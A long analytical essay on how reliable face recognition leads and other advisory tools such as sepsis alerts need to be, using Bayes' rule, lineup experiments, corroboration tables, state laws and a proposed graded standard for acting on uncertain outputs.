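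The calculation should also include correct outputs that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 3 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they lose 285 good results while stopping 200 bad ones. That may be a sensible trade if a bad result leads to an arrest and a lost one only means more detective work, but not if each lost result is a missed case of sepsis.

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose the second also catches 40 percent of the 500 errors. If their misses are unrelated, 180 errors will get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 300 will. The organization can measure how much their misses overlap by sending some of the inserted errors to both reviewers, without telling the second what the first decided.

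## Calculating what a lead is worth and what corroborates it

An investigator needs to know the chance that a lead is right. This depends both on error rates and on how often the police search for people whose pictures they don't have. Anyone who can estimate that chance can also work out how much a lineup, a phone record or an alibi should change it.

### Why a search without a threshold always finds someone

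Without a score threshold, a face search returns the highest-scoring faces in the database however low the scores are, as Grother (2026) illustrates in *Face Recognition*, a NIST slide set. Rouse quotes NIST's conclusion that a search returning a fixed number of candidates has a false positive rate of 100 percent for anyone who isn't in the database. If the culprit isn't in the database, the officer has to reject every face on the list, which gets harder as the list gets longer. The National Academies calculated that a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1 percent of strangers' faces has about a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one in a list of 50. The actual chance may be higher, because the software picks those 50 strangers for their resemblance to the culprit.

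A larger database makes wrong matches more convincing, because the closest match among a million strangers will usually look more like the culprit than the closest among a thousand. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) notes that the top wrong match in a search typically scores higher than a random pair of strangers, because its score is the maximum from a set of comparisons.

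Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool a careful witness. If p is that one-in-a-million chance, the probability that a database of N people contains at least one such lookalike is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People in the database | Chance that it contains a one-in-a-million lookalike |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 percent |
| 24,000 | 2.4 percent |
| 1 million | 63 percent |
| 10 million | over 99.9 percent |

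The formula treats every stranger as equally likely to resemble the culprit. However, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that adding men to a database makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. The search that led to him covered about 49 million driver's license and arrest photographs, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). It produced a list of 243 candidates, and the analyst chose the ninth.

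### From error rates to the chance that a lead is right

The following figures are invented. They describe the whole search, including the officer's review of the list.

- The culprit is in the database in 10 percent of searches.
- When the culprit is in the database, the search finds them 50 percent of the time.
- When the culprit isn't in the database, the officer passes on an innocent person as a lead 10 percent of the time.

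In 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database 100 times, and police get a correct lead in 50 of those searches. In the other 900, they get 90 leads to innocent people. Of the 140 leads, 50 are right, or about 36 percent. A detective who knew only that the search names an innocent person 10 percent of the time might assume that a lead was 90 percent likely to be right.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easier to add further evidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

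odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is if a claim is true than if it is false. Before the search, the odds that the culprit is in the database are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The probability of a lead is 50 percent if the culprit is there and 10 percent if not, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 9, which is 5 chances out of 14, or 36 percent.

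This leaves out cases where the culprit is in the database but the officer picks someone else. If that happened in 5 of the 100 searches, the figure would fall to about 34 percent. The officer's willingness to reject the whole list matters far more. An officer who forwarded a face after every search would produce 1,000 leads, and only 50, or 5 percent, would be right.

The next table changes one input at a time.

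| Change to the example | Chance that a lead is right |
|---|---|
| None | 36 percent |
| The search finds 90 percent of culprits who are in the database | 50 percent |
| The search finds all of them | 53 percent |
| It names an innocent person 1 percent of the time, not 10 | 85 percent |
| It names an innocent person 30 percent of the time | 16 percent |
| Half of all culprits are in the database | 83 percent |
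| Only 2 percent of culprits are in the database | 9 percent |

In this example, nearly half of the leads would be wrong even if the software never missed anyone. Vendors tend to advertise how rarely their software misses people, and Virginia's 98 percent rule tests the same thing, but a detective with a lead learns more from the other two figures.

A larger database can make a lead more reliable. Suppose that adding driver's license photographs raised the share of culprits in the database from 10 to 60 percent and doubled the rate of false leads to 20 percent. The chance that a lead is right would rise from 36 to 79 percent. But the people wrongly identified would look more like the culprit, and many more innocent people would be at risk of becoming false leads.

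A lead can also be worth less for some groups than for others. The British test described earlier found false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white people and 5.5 percent for Black people. With those rates and the example's other two figures, a lead would be right more than 99 percent of the time when the culprit is white but only 50 percent of the time when the culprit is Black. Real enrollment and detection rates probably differ between groups too, so an agency would need its own figures for each group.

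The share of culprits in the database is usually the hardest input to find. An agency could look at crimes it solved by other means, such as DNA or an arrest at the scene, and check whether the culprit's picture was already on file. Those cases may not be typical of the ones in which police run a face search. If the agency knew only that the share was between 5 and 30 percent, the chance that a lead was right would be between 21 and 68 percent. A detective shouldn't present such an estimate to a judge as a measurement, but even this wide range is enough to rule out treating the lead as an identification.

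Other pictures in the database can help a detective judge a particular lead. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, reasoned that if the top-ranked face is the culprit's, that person's other pictures should rank near the top too. A stranger who matched because of a beard or the lighting may have only one picture near the top. In a test with good photographs of white women, when another picture of the top-ranked person came second, that person was the right one about 85 percent of the time.

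The researchers ran each search once with the right person in the database and once without, so they started from even odds. Going from even odds to 85 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. If only 10 percent of culprits are in the database, the same clue makes the lead about 39 percent likely to be right. The clue is still worth checking, because doing so takes no extra effort and it may be more dependable than the score. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) also found that agreement on the top-ranked identity was a better predictor of whether someone was in the database than a score threshold. In the Williams case, the lead was an outdated license photograph. The database held both current and expired licenses, so the analyst could have checked where any newer picture of Williams ranked.

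### What a lineup adds

Suppose the detective puts the person from the 36 percent lead into a photo lineup, and the witness picks them. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50 percent of the time, the value of the pick depends on how often they pick an innocent suspect.

If the police had chosen the suspect for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as an anonymous tip, an innocent suspect would look no more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup. Suppose witnesses pick an innocent suspect 5 percent of the time in that case. But a face search selects people because they look like the culprit, so witnesses might pick an innocent suspect found that way 30 percent of the time. The table applies both rates to the 140 leads.

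| How often witnesses pick an innocent suspect | Guilty suspects picked, out of 50 | Innocent suspects picked, out of 90 | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 25 | 4.5 | 85 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 | 27 | 48 percent |

The likelihood ratio of the pick is 10 in the first row and only about 1.7 in the second. A detective who ignores how the software chose the suspect will therefore think the lineup has nearly settled the case, when more than half of the people picked are innocent.

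Moy (2021) warned in *Facing Injustice* that a face search may find an innocent person whom an eyewitness can't tell apart from the culprit, and argued that this could increase wrongful convictions. Rouse compares a lineup to an experiment. If the witness picks the suspect, the natural explanation is that the witness has seen the suspect before. But if a face search found the suspect, the witness may have picked them only because they look like the person the witness saw. Statisticians call such a hidden alternative cause a confounding variable.

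Lookalikes were misleading witnesses before police used face recognition. Richard Jones spent about 17 years in prison after a court convicted him of armed robbery in 2000. Other prisoners sometimes told him that he looked like a man named Richard Amos, who turned out to have lived at an address connected with the crime. The witness who had identified Jones couldn't tell the two men apart in side-by-side pictures. The police presumably came across Jones by bad luck, but a face search is designed to find people who look alike.

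Eyewitness mistakes are common even without this problem. *Man vs. Machine* (Bowen, 2022) cites Innocence Project figures in which eyewitness misidentification helped convict 252 of 367 people later cleared by DNA evidence.

Courts have mostly asked whether the police steered the witness, for example by making one picture stand out. Rouse reports that in *State v. Arteaga*, the New Jersey court held that the reason someone is in a lineup has no bearing on whether the procedure was unduly suggestive. But even when an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect runs the lineup perfectly, the witness's pick can be very weak evidence, because the problem arose when the software chose the suspect.

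A witness who rejects the suspect also provides evidence. In the example, witnesses fail to pick 50 percent of guilty suspects and 70 percent of innocent lookalikes, so a rejection lowers the chance of guilt from 36 to about 28 percent. That drop isn't enough to clear anyone, but a detective who counts a pick as support for the lead should also count a rejection against it.

### An experiment with lookalikes

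The 30 percent in the example is invented, but Argueta and colleagues have measured a similar rate. They showed photo lineups to 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. To learn a man's face, each student sorted eight photographs into pictures of him and pictures of other men. After a short break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man.

Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar face that software found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photographs. The other five people, known as fillers, were the same in every lineup.

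| Who was in the lineup | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 55 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Closest lookalike from 500 pictures | 8 percent | 32 percent | 60 percent |
| Closest lookalike from 5,000 pictures | 9 percent | 34 percent | 57 percent |
| Closest lookalike from 24,000 pictures | 20 percent | 42 percent | 38 percent |

Students picked the lookalike from the largest database more than twice as often as the others. A pick therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 with the smallest database and 2.7 with the largest. A pick would raise the chance of guilt from the lead's 36 percent to 79 percent with the smallest database and 60 percent with the largest.

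The experiment used only eight culprits, all Black men, so a few unusually close lookalikes could have strongly affected the results. The researchers also tested the largest database in a second phase, with some different culprits. They found practically no difference between databases of 500 and 5,000 pictures, so nobody can use these results to calculate the rate for a database of 49 million. That rate is probably higher than 20 percent, because a database that size would contain closer lookalikes, and real witnesses often see the culprit only briefly and under stress.

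A trained examiner might reject some of the lookalikes before they reached a lineup. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would change the overall result, because the top candidates from a large database all look more like the culprit. They also cite a 2024 study in which examiners did worse with lists from newer, more accurate algorithms, whose wrong candidates were harder to tell from the right one.

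The paper concludes that larger databases also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked someone rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and the smallest could easily be due to chance, and the averages include students who picked fillers.

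Police could try to protect innocent lookalikes by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit just as closely. A mistaken witness would then have only about a one in six chance of picking the suspect. But according to research that Rouse cites, witnesses also find it harder to pick the real culprit from such a lineup, so police would lose some correct identifications.

### Which evidence is independent

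Corroboration is independent when its errors don't depend on the errors of the tool that produced the lead. A detective can test for this by imagining two innocent people, one who looks like the culprit and one who doesn't. If the evidence is equally likely to point to either of them, it is independent of the face search.

| Evidence | Independent of the face search? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A witness picks the suspect from a lineup | No | Witnesses are more likely to pick a lookalike |
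| An officer compares the photographs | No | The officer is judging the same resemblance |
| A second algorithm searches with the same image | Mostly not | It may find the same lookalike |
| The suspect has an arrest record | No, if the search used booking photographs | Everyone in that database has been arrested |
| Phone, toll or bank records place the suspect at the scene | Yes | Looking like the culprit doesn't move a phone |
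| Stolen goods, DNA or fingerprints | Yes | They don't depend on the suspect's face |
| Records place the suspect somewhere else | Yes | A lookalike can have an alibi as easily as anyone else |

Fingerprints belong on the list even though a fingerprint search misled the FBI in the Mayfield case. That search selected Brandon Mayfield from millions of people because his prints were similar. If a face search produces a suspect whose prints then match those at the scene, the match is much stronger evidence, because the suspect wasn't selected for having similar prints.

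Police have sometimes accepted checks even weaker than an ordinary lineup. In the Williams case, they showed the lineup to someone who hadn't seen the theft and had only watched the surveillance video. Like the software, that person was comparing Williams's picture with the same poor recording.

Independent evidence can still be weak. Suppose a culprit's phone would connect to a mast near the shop 60 percent of the time, because some culprits leave their phones at home. If an innocent person's phone would connect there at the time of the crime 1 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60, and a connection raises the chance that the lead is right from 36 to 97 percent. If the suspect works next door and is there 30 percent of the time, the ratio is only 2, and the chance rises to 53 percent.

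Alibi records are usually the best evidence to look for first. Suppose that 40 percent of innocent people, but only 1 percent of guilty ones, have a record such as a timed card payment far away. Finding one would cut a suspect's chance of guilt from 48 percent after the lineup to about 2 percent. Finding nothing would raise it only to about 60 percent. Most innocent people would have no such record either, so a detective should not treat a missing alibi as confirmation of guilt.

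Evidence can be independent even if the police would never have found it without the face recognition search. A bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 4695, defines evidence as "derived" from face recognition if the government would not have had it otherwise, unless the government would inevitably have found it by other means. That definition is reasonable for deciding what a court should exclude or a prosecutor should disclose, but it is too broad for judging corroboration. It would cover stolen watches that police found in a suspect's home after following up a match, even though the watches are good evidence of guilt regardless of why the police looked there.

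The same reasoning applies outside policing. In the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. A nurse who confirms the alert by checking the heart rate and temperature the model already used adds little evidence. A new laboratory test adds more, because a cause of fast pulse other than sepsis, such as pain, usually won't affect the test result.

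### "Sole basis" laws and the Detroit settlement

Several American states, including Washington, Colorado and Alabama, forbid police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Such a law would prevent an arrest like that of Nijeer Parks, whose file contained nothing except the match. But it requires only some other evidence, which may be just a witness picking the person the software selected. In the worked example, that identification makes an arrest possible even though the suspect is still more likely innocent than guilty.

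The police could reply that probable cause doesn't require a better than even chance of guilt, and that a judge might properly authorize an arrest at 48 percent. That may be legally correct, but the judge ought to know that the figure is nearer 48 percent than 85, and can't learn that from a witness's confident choice.

Detroit went further when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. Before holding that lineup, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

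Indiana has adopted a similar idea statewide. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without other evidence "to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime." The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The law doesn't require the other evidence to be independent or specify how strong it must be, so an officer might try to meet the requirement with an old arrest for a similar crime.

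The table compares the outcome under each rule if police had only a face match and a witness who picked the suspect from a lineup.

| Rule | Could police make the arrest? |
|---|---|
| Washington, Colorado and Alabama: a match can't be the sole basis | Probably, because the lineup is additional evidence |
| Maryland: police need additional, independently obtained evidence | Only if a court accepts the lineup as independent |
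| Virginia: police can't use a match in a warrant application to show probable cause | Possibly, because the judge sees only the lineup result |
| Indiana: no lineup without other evidence | No, because police couldn't have held the lineup |
| Detroit: no lineup without independent and reliable evidence | No, for the same reason |

Like the lead-only policies described earlier, Virginia's rule can keep the judge from learning why the suspect was in the lineup, and so from discounting the witness's choice. The rule may still sound the strictest of the state laws. When legislators were considering it, Senator Scott Surovell told Public News Service (2022) that a match could help clear someone but not establish probable cause.

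Detroit's rule may force police to drop a correct lead. After a street robbery, the victim's memory may be the only evidence apart from a blurred video, and the rule then keeps police from holding a lineup. It also removes the chance that the victim would reject the suspect, which would count in the suspect's favor. Some of these cases could still go forward if detectives looked harder for phone records, stolen property or a second camera, but others could not.

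"Sole basis" laws can also be too strict. If searches for people who weren't in the database named an innocent person only 0.1 percent of the time, a lead in the worked example would be right about 98 percent of the time. The law would forbid an arrest on that lead alone, but allow an arrest after a lineup when the chance of having the right person was 48 percent. No police department is known to have measured its own searches well enough to justify a figure like 98 percent, so for now this is a good reason to measure error rates rather than to relax the laws.

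## Choosing how reliable an advisory output must be

An agency that knows how often its tool is wrong, and how often its staff notice, still has to decide whether those rates are good enough. People disagree about this partly because they have different uses in mind. Someone who imagines the output leading a detective to check an alibi will tolerate far more errors than someone who imagines it leading to an arrest.

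### The case for following any lead

Opponents of reliability tests for leads can point to the search for the Golden State Killer. In 2018, California detectives identified Joseph DeAngelo, who later admitted 13 murders, by comparing crime scene DNA with profiles uploaded to a genealogy website. Nobody had measured how often such searches led to the wrong family. A year earlier, another genealogy search had led investigators to an innocent man in an Oregon nursing home, but a DNA sample cleared him. Detectives also compared DeAngelo's own DNA with the killer's before they arrested him. Because this final check was so good, the lead's error rate hardly mattered, and a rule requiring years of validation could have left him free.

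Delay can also harm patients. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated a warning system in 19 Californian hospitals. Among patients whose condition reached the alert threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was about 16 percent lower where the system was running than where it wasn't yet. A hospital that waited another year for more evidence would have gone without that benefit. The researchers could measure the benefit only because the hospitals started using the system at different times, so an organization can sometimes test a tool while introducing it.

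The argument depends on a later check that catches errors before they do harm. DNA did that for the man in Oregon. In American face recognition cases, the later check has often been a lineup that the search had biased, or a judge who didn't know about the search.

Human error is a reason to test both the officer and the software, though supporters also cite it to argue that singling out software is unfair. Researchers told the UK Parliament in evidence that most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces but think the task is easier than it is. If the officer and the software each make many mistakes, only a comparison on the same images can show which makes fewer, or whether they do better together.

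### Scrutiny according to the tool's role

Henry Perritt, a retired law professor, thinks the amount of scrutiny should depend on the technology's role in the case (*Defending Face-Recognition Technology (And Defending Against It)*, 2020). He thinks defendants should always be able to learn whether police used face recognition. If it played a significant role in singling them out, they should be able to examine that role, and if the role was substantial, they should be able to challenge the technology's reliability. But if other evidence is enough to identify the culprit, a defendant shouldn't be able to turn the trial into a debate about surveillance.

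This saves courts from holding a long hearing about software that made no difference. But nobody knows how large a role a lead will play until the investigation is over. A police department has to choose its software before then, and an innocent person may already be in jail by the time a lawyer can show that the lead played a substantial role. Perritt acknowledges the harm of a wrongful accusation but replies that anyone accused of a crime faces it, and that existing steps such as bail, grand juries and probable cause hearings are the remedy. How often the tool is wrong rarely comes up in those steps.

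Perritt also makes the objection about human error more carefully than most, arguing that a law that specifically disfavors face recognition is justified only if evidence shows that the technology makes mistaken identifications more likely. Perritt applies this to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The surveillance image may have been too poor, the lineup may have been badly chosen, and the store's security contractor who picked Williams may have been mistaken. Perritt argues that banning the software would not have fixed any of these problems.

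That is true of the problems in general, but not of what happened to Williams. Without the search, police would probably never have shown his picture to anyone. Comparing error rates also leaves out the number of searches. Suppose detectives using books of mugshots identify 100 suspects a year and are wrong about 20, while a face search identifies 1,000 and is wrong about 100. The search has half the error rate but puts five times as many innocent people under suspicion. A city might reasonably prefer it because it also finds 900 culprits instead of 80, but the city should know about the additional innocent suspects when it decides.

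Perritt cites NIST tests with error rates as low as 0.2 percent to support the claim that face matching is more accurate than lineups. Those tests measured algorithms working on mostly good photographs, whereas witnesses in real lineups had often seen a stranger briefly and under stress. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same crimes and include the officer who reviews the algorithm's list of possible matches.

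### A known error rate for every lead

Police departments tell officers to confirm a match with other evidence, but Clare Garvie found that few policies, if any, explain how much is enough, according to ASIS International's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies*. She argues for measuring error rates because departments can't easily set that standard without them, since the amount of evidence needed depends on how strong the lead was.

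Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a detective wants to be 90 percent sure of having the right person. The table uses three of the invented leads from the earlier example.

| Chance that the lead is right | Likelihood ratio the other evidence needs |
|---|---|
| 85 percent | about 1.6 |
| 36 percent | about 16 |
| 5 percent | about 170 |

Weak evidence would be enough in the first row, but the last row requires evidence nearly as strong as a good fingerprint. A detective needs to know which row applies to decide when to stop investigating.

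A detective who knows only that a search does much better than chance has learned something from the result and can sensibly spend an hour on it. For leads, then, PCAST goes too far in calling an examiner's claim of similarity "scientifically meaningless" without estimates of accuracy, a view Garvie quotes in the NACDL guide.

It is reasonable to require an error rate from a source that someone can test, and to treat an untestable source with more suspicion. Police can run a face search a thousand times on people whose identities they know, and a department can also test officers who match faces. Police can't test an anonymous caller who rings once and hangs up. Limiting the requirement to testable sources therefore meets a stronger objection, which is that requiring an error rate for every lead would stop police from using anonymous tips.

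### Forbidding some uses

Some opponents of face recognition want to forbid certain uses even if the technology works perfectly. A system that correctly named everyone at a demonstration would still end the crowd's anonymity, and people might stay away. British civil liberties groups have called live face recognition, which checks passersby against a watchlist, "intrusive" and "indiscriminate," according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using face recognition.

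Even Perritt would restrict scans of crowds. Perritt's draft statute would let police freely search a database with a picture from a crime scene or an artist's sketch, but would require a judge's approval for broader uses. Officers would have to swear that traditional methods had failed and that the images probably included the person they wanted. They would also have to destroy any matches to other people.

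Banning face recognition because it is inaccurate has a serious problem, which is that police who lose the software will still look for suspects, perhaps with mugshots and eyewitnesses, and may make more mistakes per suspect. A ban based on privacy doesn't have this problem, because better accuracy would only make the intrusion more effective. The Center on Privacy & Technology's report on face recognition acknowledged the ethical case for a ban but concentrated on whether the technology does what police want it to do.

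Legislators can also weaken a ban by exempting advice. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has forbidden systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. This is a better exemption than one for anything labeled advisory, because it requires independent facts established before the software's result, so a person's signature on that result isn't enough.

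### Informants, drug dogs and polygraphs

American law already has rules for other sources of unproven reliability. The leading case on informants, *Illinois v. Gates*, began in 1978 when police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs and describing their upcoming trip to pick up more in Florida. Police confirmed much of the travel plan, though the letter had some details wrong, and a judge issued a search warrant. Officers found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the couple's car. The Supreme Court upheld the warrant without knowing who wrote the letter or how often such letters are right.

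*Gates* therefore supports letting police act on a source with no known error rate if they corroborate it well. But the letter in that case correctly predicted unusual travel that few outsiders would have known about, which suggested that the writer also knew about the drugs. A face search only finds a person who looks like the culprit, and an officer who then confirms that person's age, height and address has learned nothing more about the crime.

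A later case, *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), is a closer comparison. An anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a man there who matched the description and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search illegal, because an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means but doesn't show that the caller knows about a crime. By the same reasoning, a suspect's resemblance to the description would not confirm a face match.

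In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog signaled that it smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, which the dog was not trained to detect. Florida's highest court had ruled that police must produce a dog's field record, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement as too rigid. If a dog has performed well in a genuine certification or training program, a judge can normally presume that its alert establishes probable cause, but the defendant may challenge the tests or the dog's performance.

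*Harris* gives more support to black-box studies than to a lack of testing, though police could cite it to argue that face recognition needs no detailed error records. The Court preferred controlled tests to field records because the testers know where they have hidden the drugs. In the field, nobody notices the drugs a dog misses, and a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that someone removed earlier. A department whose officers had never taken a controlled test on poor images could not offer the kind of controlled-test evidence that Aldo's handler offered.

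The dog cases also show that a source's reliability can depend on the person using it. *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reports a test in which 18 dogs and their handlers searched rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers believed that some rooms did contain them, and they reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. A certification test in which the handler knows where the drugs are would miss this problem, just as a vendor's benchmark doesn't measure the effect of the officer who chooses from the list.

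Polygraphs, or lie detectors, are considered acceptable in some settings and not in others. American courts usually keep the results from juries, but police and intelligence agencies use the tests to guide interviews and screen staff. In 1988, Congress barred most private employers from using them. An employer investigating a theft may still test an employee it reasonably suspects, but can't fire the person over the result without other supporting evidence. This requirement resembles the "sole basis" laws on face recognition.

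Screening a whole workforce causes far more false accusations than testing a few suspects. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, considered an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Only about 1 in 200 of the employees flagged would be a spy, even though the calculation assumed a more accurate test than the evidence justified. The problem is worse in a face search, which compares each picture with millions of people.

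A wrong result can also remove suspicion from a guilty person. Gary Ridgway, the Green River Killer, passed a polygraph in 1984 and murdered several more women before DNA led to his arrest in 2001. An agency that tests a tool only for false accusations will miss this harm.

All these comparisons fail to account for scale. An informant usually knows the people they accuse, a dog can sniff only so many cars, and a polygraph examination takes hours. By 2016, according to the NACDL guide, agencies were running about 8,000 searches a month on the Pinellas County face recognition system alone. If 9 percent of those searches produced a lead to an innocent person, as in the earlier invented example, that would be 720 such leads a month. A badly chosen setting affects every search until someone changes it, so it can affect far more cases than a lying informant does.

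Police can also question an informant about how they know something, and a defense lawyer can cross-examine a dog's handler. Neither can question an algorithm, and a similarity score doesn't explain the match. An agency can, however, test software repeatedly, and so learn far more about its average performance than about an informant's. Testing can partly replace questioning, but it measures the error rate across many searches and can't show what went wrong in a particular one.

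### Investigative and evaluative opinions

*Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance from the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, distinguishes investigative opinions, which provide leads, from evaluative opinions, which provide evidence.

An investigative opinion starts with a finding and offers possible explanations, such as where a fiber might have come from. Under the guidance, practitioners should make clear that these opinions do not indicate how strongly the finding supports any of the explanations. An evaluative opinion starts with two competing claims, usually the prosecution's and the defense's, and gives a likelihood ratio for the finding, in numbers or in words.

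A candidate list is investigative because it suggests people who might be the person in the picture. This supports the police view that a lead can be useful without a stated strength. But an arrest requires a judgment about the strength of the evidence, which an investigative opinion doesn't provide. An officer who arrests someone because they were top of the list has used it for a purpose the guidance specifically excludes. The Regulator advises practitioners to use another type of interpretation "if a value of evidence is the desired aim."

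The guidance also warns that even a strong evaluative opinion doesn't show which claim is more likely to be true, because that depends on the other evidence. For a face match, that evidence includes the chance that the culprit was in the database.

### England's forensic science code

Investigative forensic work can be regulated. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a statutory code whose current version took effect on October 2, 2025, covers several activities whose only purpose is to direct an investigation. For most of them, it requires accreditation, meaning that an outside body has checked the unit's methods and staff against an international standard. The unit must also have validated its methods.

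| Activity | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| A computer search that suggests candidates for a fingerprint comparison | Accreditation |
| Screening shoes to recommend whether a full comparison is worthwhile | Accreditation |
| Linking crime scenes by the pattern of shoe prints | Accreditation, or compliance with a simpler police framework |
| Linking bullets or cartridge cases to a scene or gun for intelligence | Accreditation |
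| Comparing faces for an expert report | Accreditation |
| Searching a database by face recognition | Nothing, because the code excludes it |
| Any method that uses dogs | Nothing, because the code excludes it |

The treatment of fingerprint searches is hard to reconcile with that of face searches. Both produce a list of similar candidates for a person to review, and in the Mayfield case a fingerprint search misled experts. Noyes and Moreton explain in *Written evidence (NTL0026)* that a British operator passes any viable face match to investigators as a lead. The operator who chose the suspect does not need accreditation under the code, although an expert who later compares the same two faces for a court does.

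The rule for shoe prints is more consistent. A unit can use the simpler framework if it only links scenes to each other, but it needs accreditation if it intends the results to support work on a particular person's shoes. The examination is the same in both cases, but the requirement depends on how the result will be used.

The code also handles urgent cases sensibly. A court may need to know within hours whether an object legally counts as a firearm to decide whether to keep a suspect in custody. The Regulator can allow an unaccredited process for this, but an accredited unit must examine the weapon within 72 hours of the court's decision. An agency could likewise act on an urgent AI lead first and require a proper check within a fixed time.

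The code leaves out face searches, but the British government has tested them. The Home Office says of its new national search service that "no decisions will be made by the algorithm," but it commissioned independent tests to help choose the settings and train operators. After tests of an older police algorithm showed bias, the department asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection with the Forensic Science Regulator's support, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*.

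The exclusion may soon matter less. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The planned rules for England and Wales are part of the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Forensic Science Regulator (2025) had told practitioners that the watchdog would probably take over the Regulator's role. If so, one body could set standards for both the search and the expert comparison that follows it.

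### How likely to be right is likely enough

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to act on an uncertain output. Let p be the chance that the output is right, C the cost of acting when it is wrong, and M the cost of failing to act when it is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger, which is the case if:

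p > C / (C + M)

If a wrong action is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent.

| How bad a wrong action is, compared with a missed one | Act if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| One-nineteenth as bad | 5 percent |
| Equally bad | 50 percent |
| Four times as bad | 80 percent |
| Nine times as bad | 90 percent |
| 99 times as bad | 99 percent |

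The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt should be at least about 91 percent to convict someone. Probable cause is a much lower standard, so a police department could lawfully make arrests that fall below this threshold.

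Nobody can measure C and M exactly, and people who agree about the facts may still assign C and M different values. A department that chooses the values itself may set C too low, because a wrongful arrest mostly harms the person arrested, while the department gets credit for a solved case. An elected council or an outside board could set and publish the ratio of C to M instead.

The rule also shows how much testing is necessary. In the earlier example, an agency with only a rough idea of how many culprits were in its database could still say that a lead was between 21 and 68 percent likely to be right. If the threshold for checking an alibi is 5 percent, a detective should check it even if the lead is only 21 percent likely to be right. If the threshold for an arrest is 90 percent, the lead is not enough even at 68 percent. The agency needs a better estimate only for actions with thresholds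 between 21 and 68 percent. Garvie is therefore right that an agency needs some idea of the error rate, but a rough estimate is often enough, and getting one need not delay a useful tool for long.

An agency can usually also look for more evidence before deciding. This is often best when the evidence is easy to get and waiting does little harm. It is a poor choice if a patient may die within the hour.

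### A graded standard

The standard below combines the positions and comparisons above, and no court or legislature has adopted it. Under this standard, the required reliability rises with how much the output influences the action, how severe the harm from a wrong action is, how hard that harm is to undo, and how weak the later checks are.

The number of errors that affect someone depends on how much the output influences the decision and on what later checks catch, while the harm from each error depends on how severe and irreversible its consequences are. A strong later check can therefore justify using a weak lead even in a murder case, as DNA did in the search for DeAngelo. But a check should count only if someone has confirmed that it takes place and catches errors. For example, the laboratory tests that are supposed to confirm field drug tests are often not done.

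| Grade | When it applies | What the agency needs before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong output wastes a little time, or a proven check would catch it before it affected anyone | A short trial on cases with known answers, and a record of errors |
| 2 | A wrong output could cause moderate harm that someone can quickly undo, and reviewers have their own information | An error rate from realistic cases, precise enough to compare with the threshold |
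| 3 | A wrong output could cause serious harm, and it largely determines the action or later checks are weak | Independent tests of the tool and its reviewers together, results for different groups, and independent evidence in each case |
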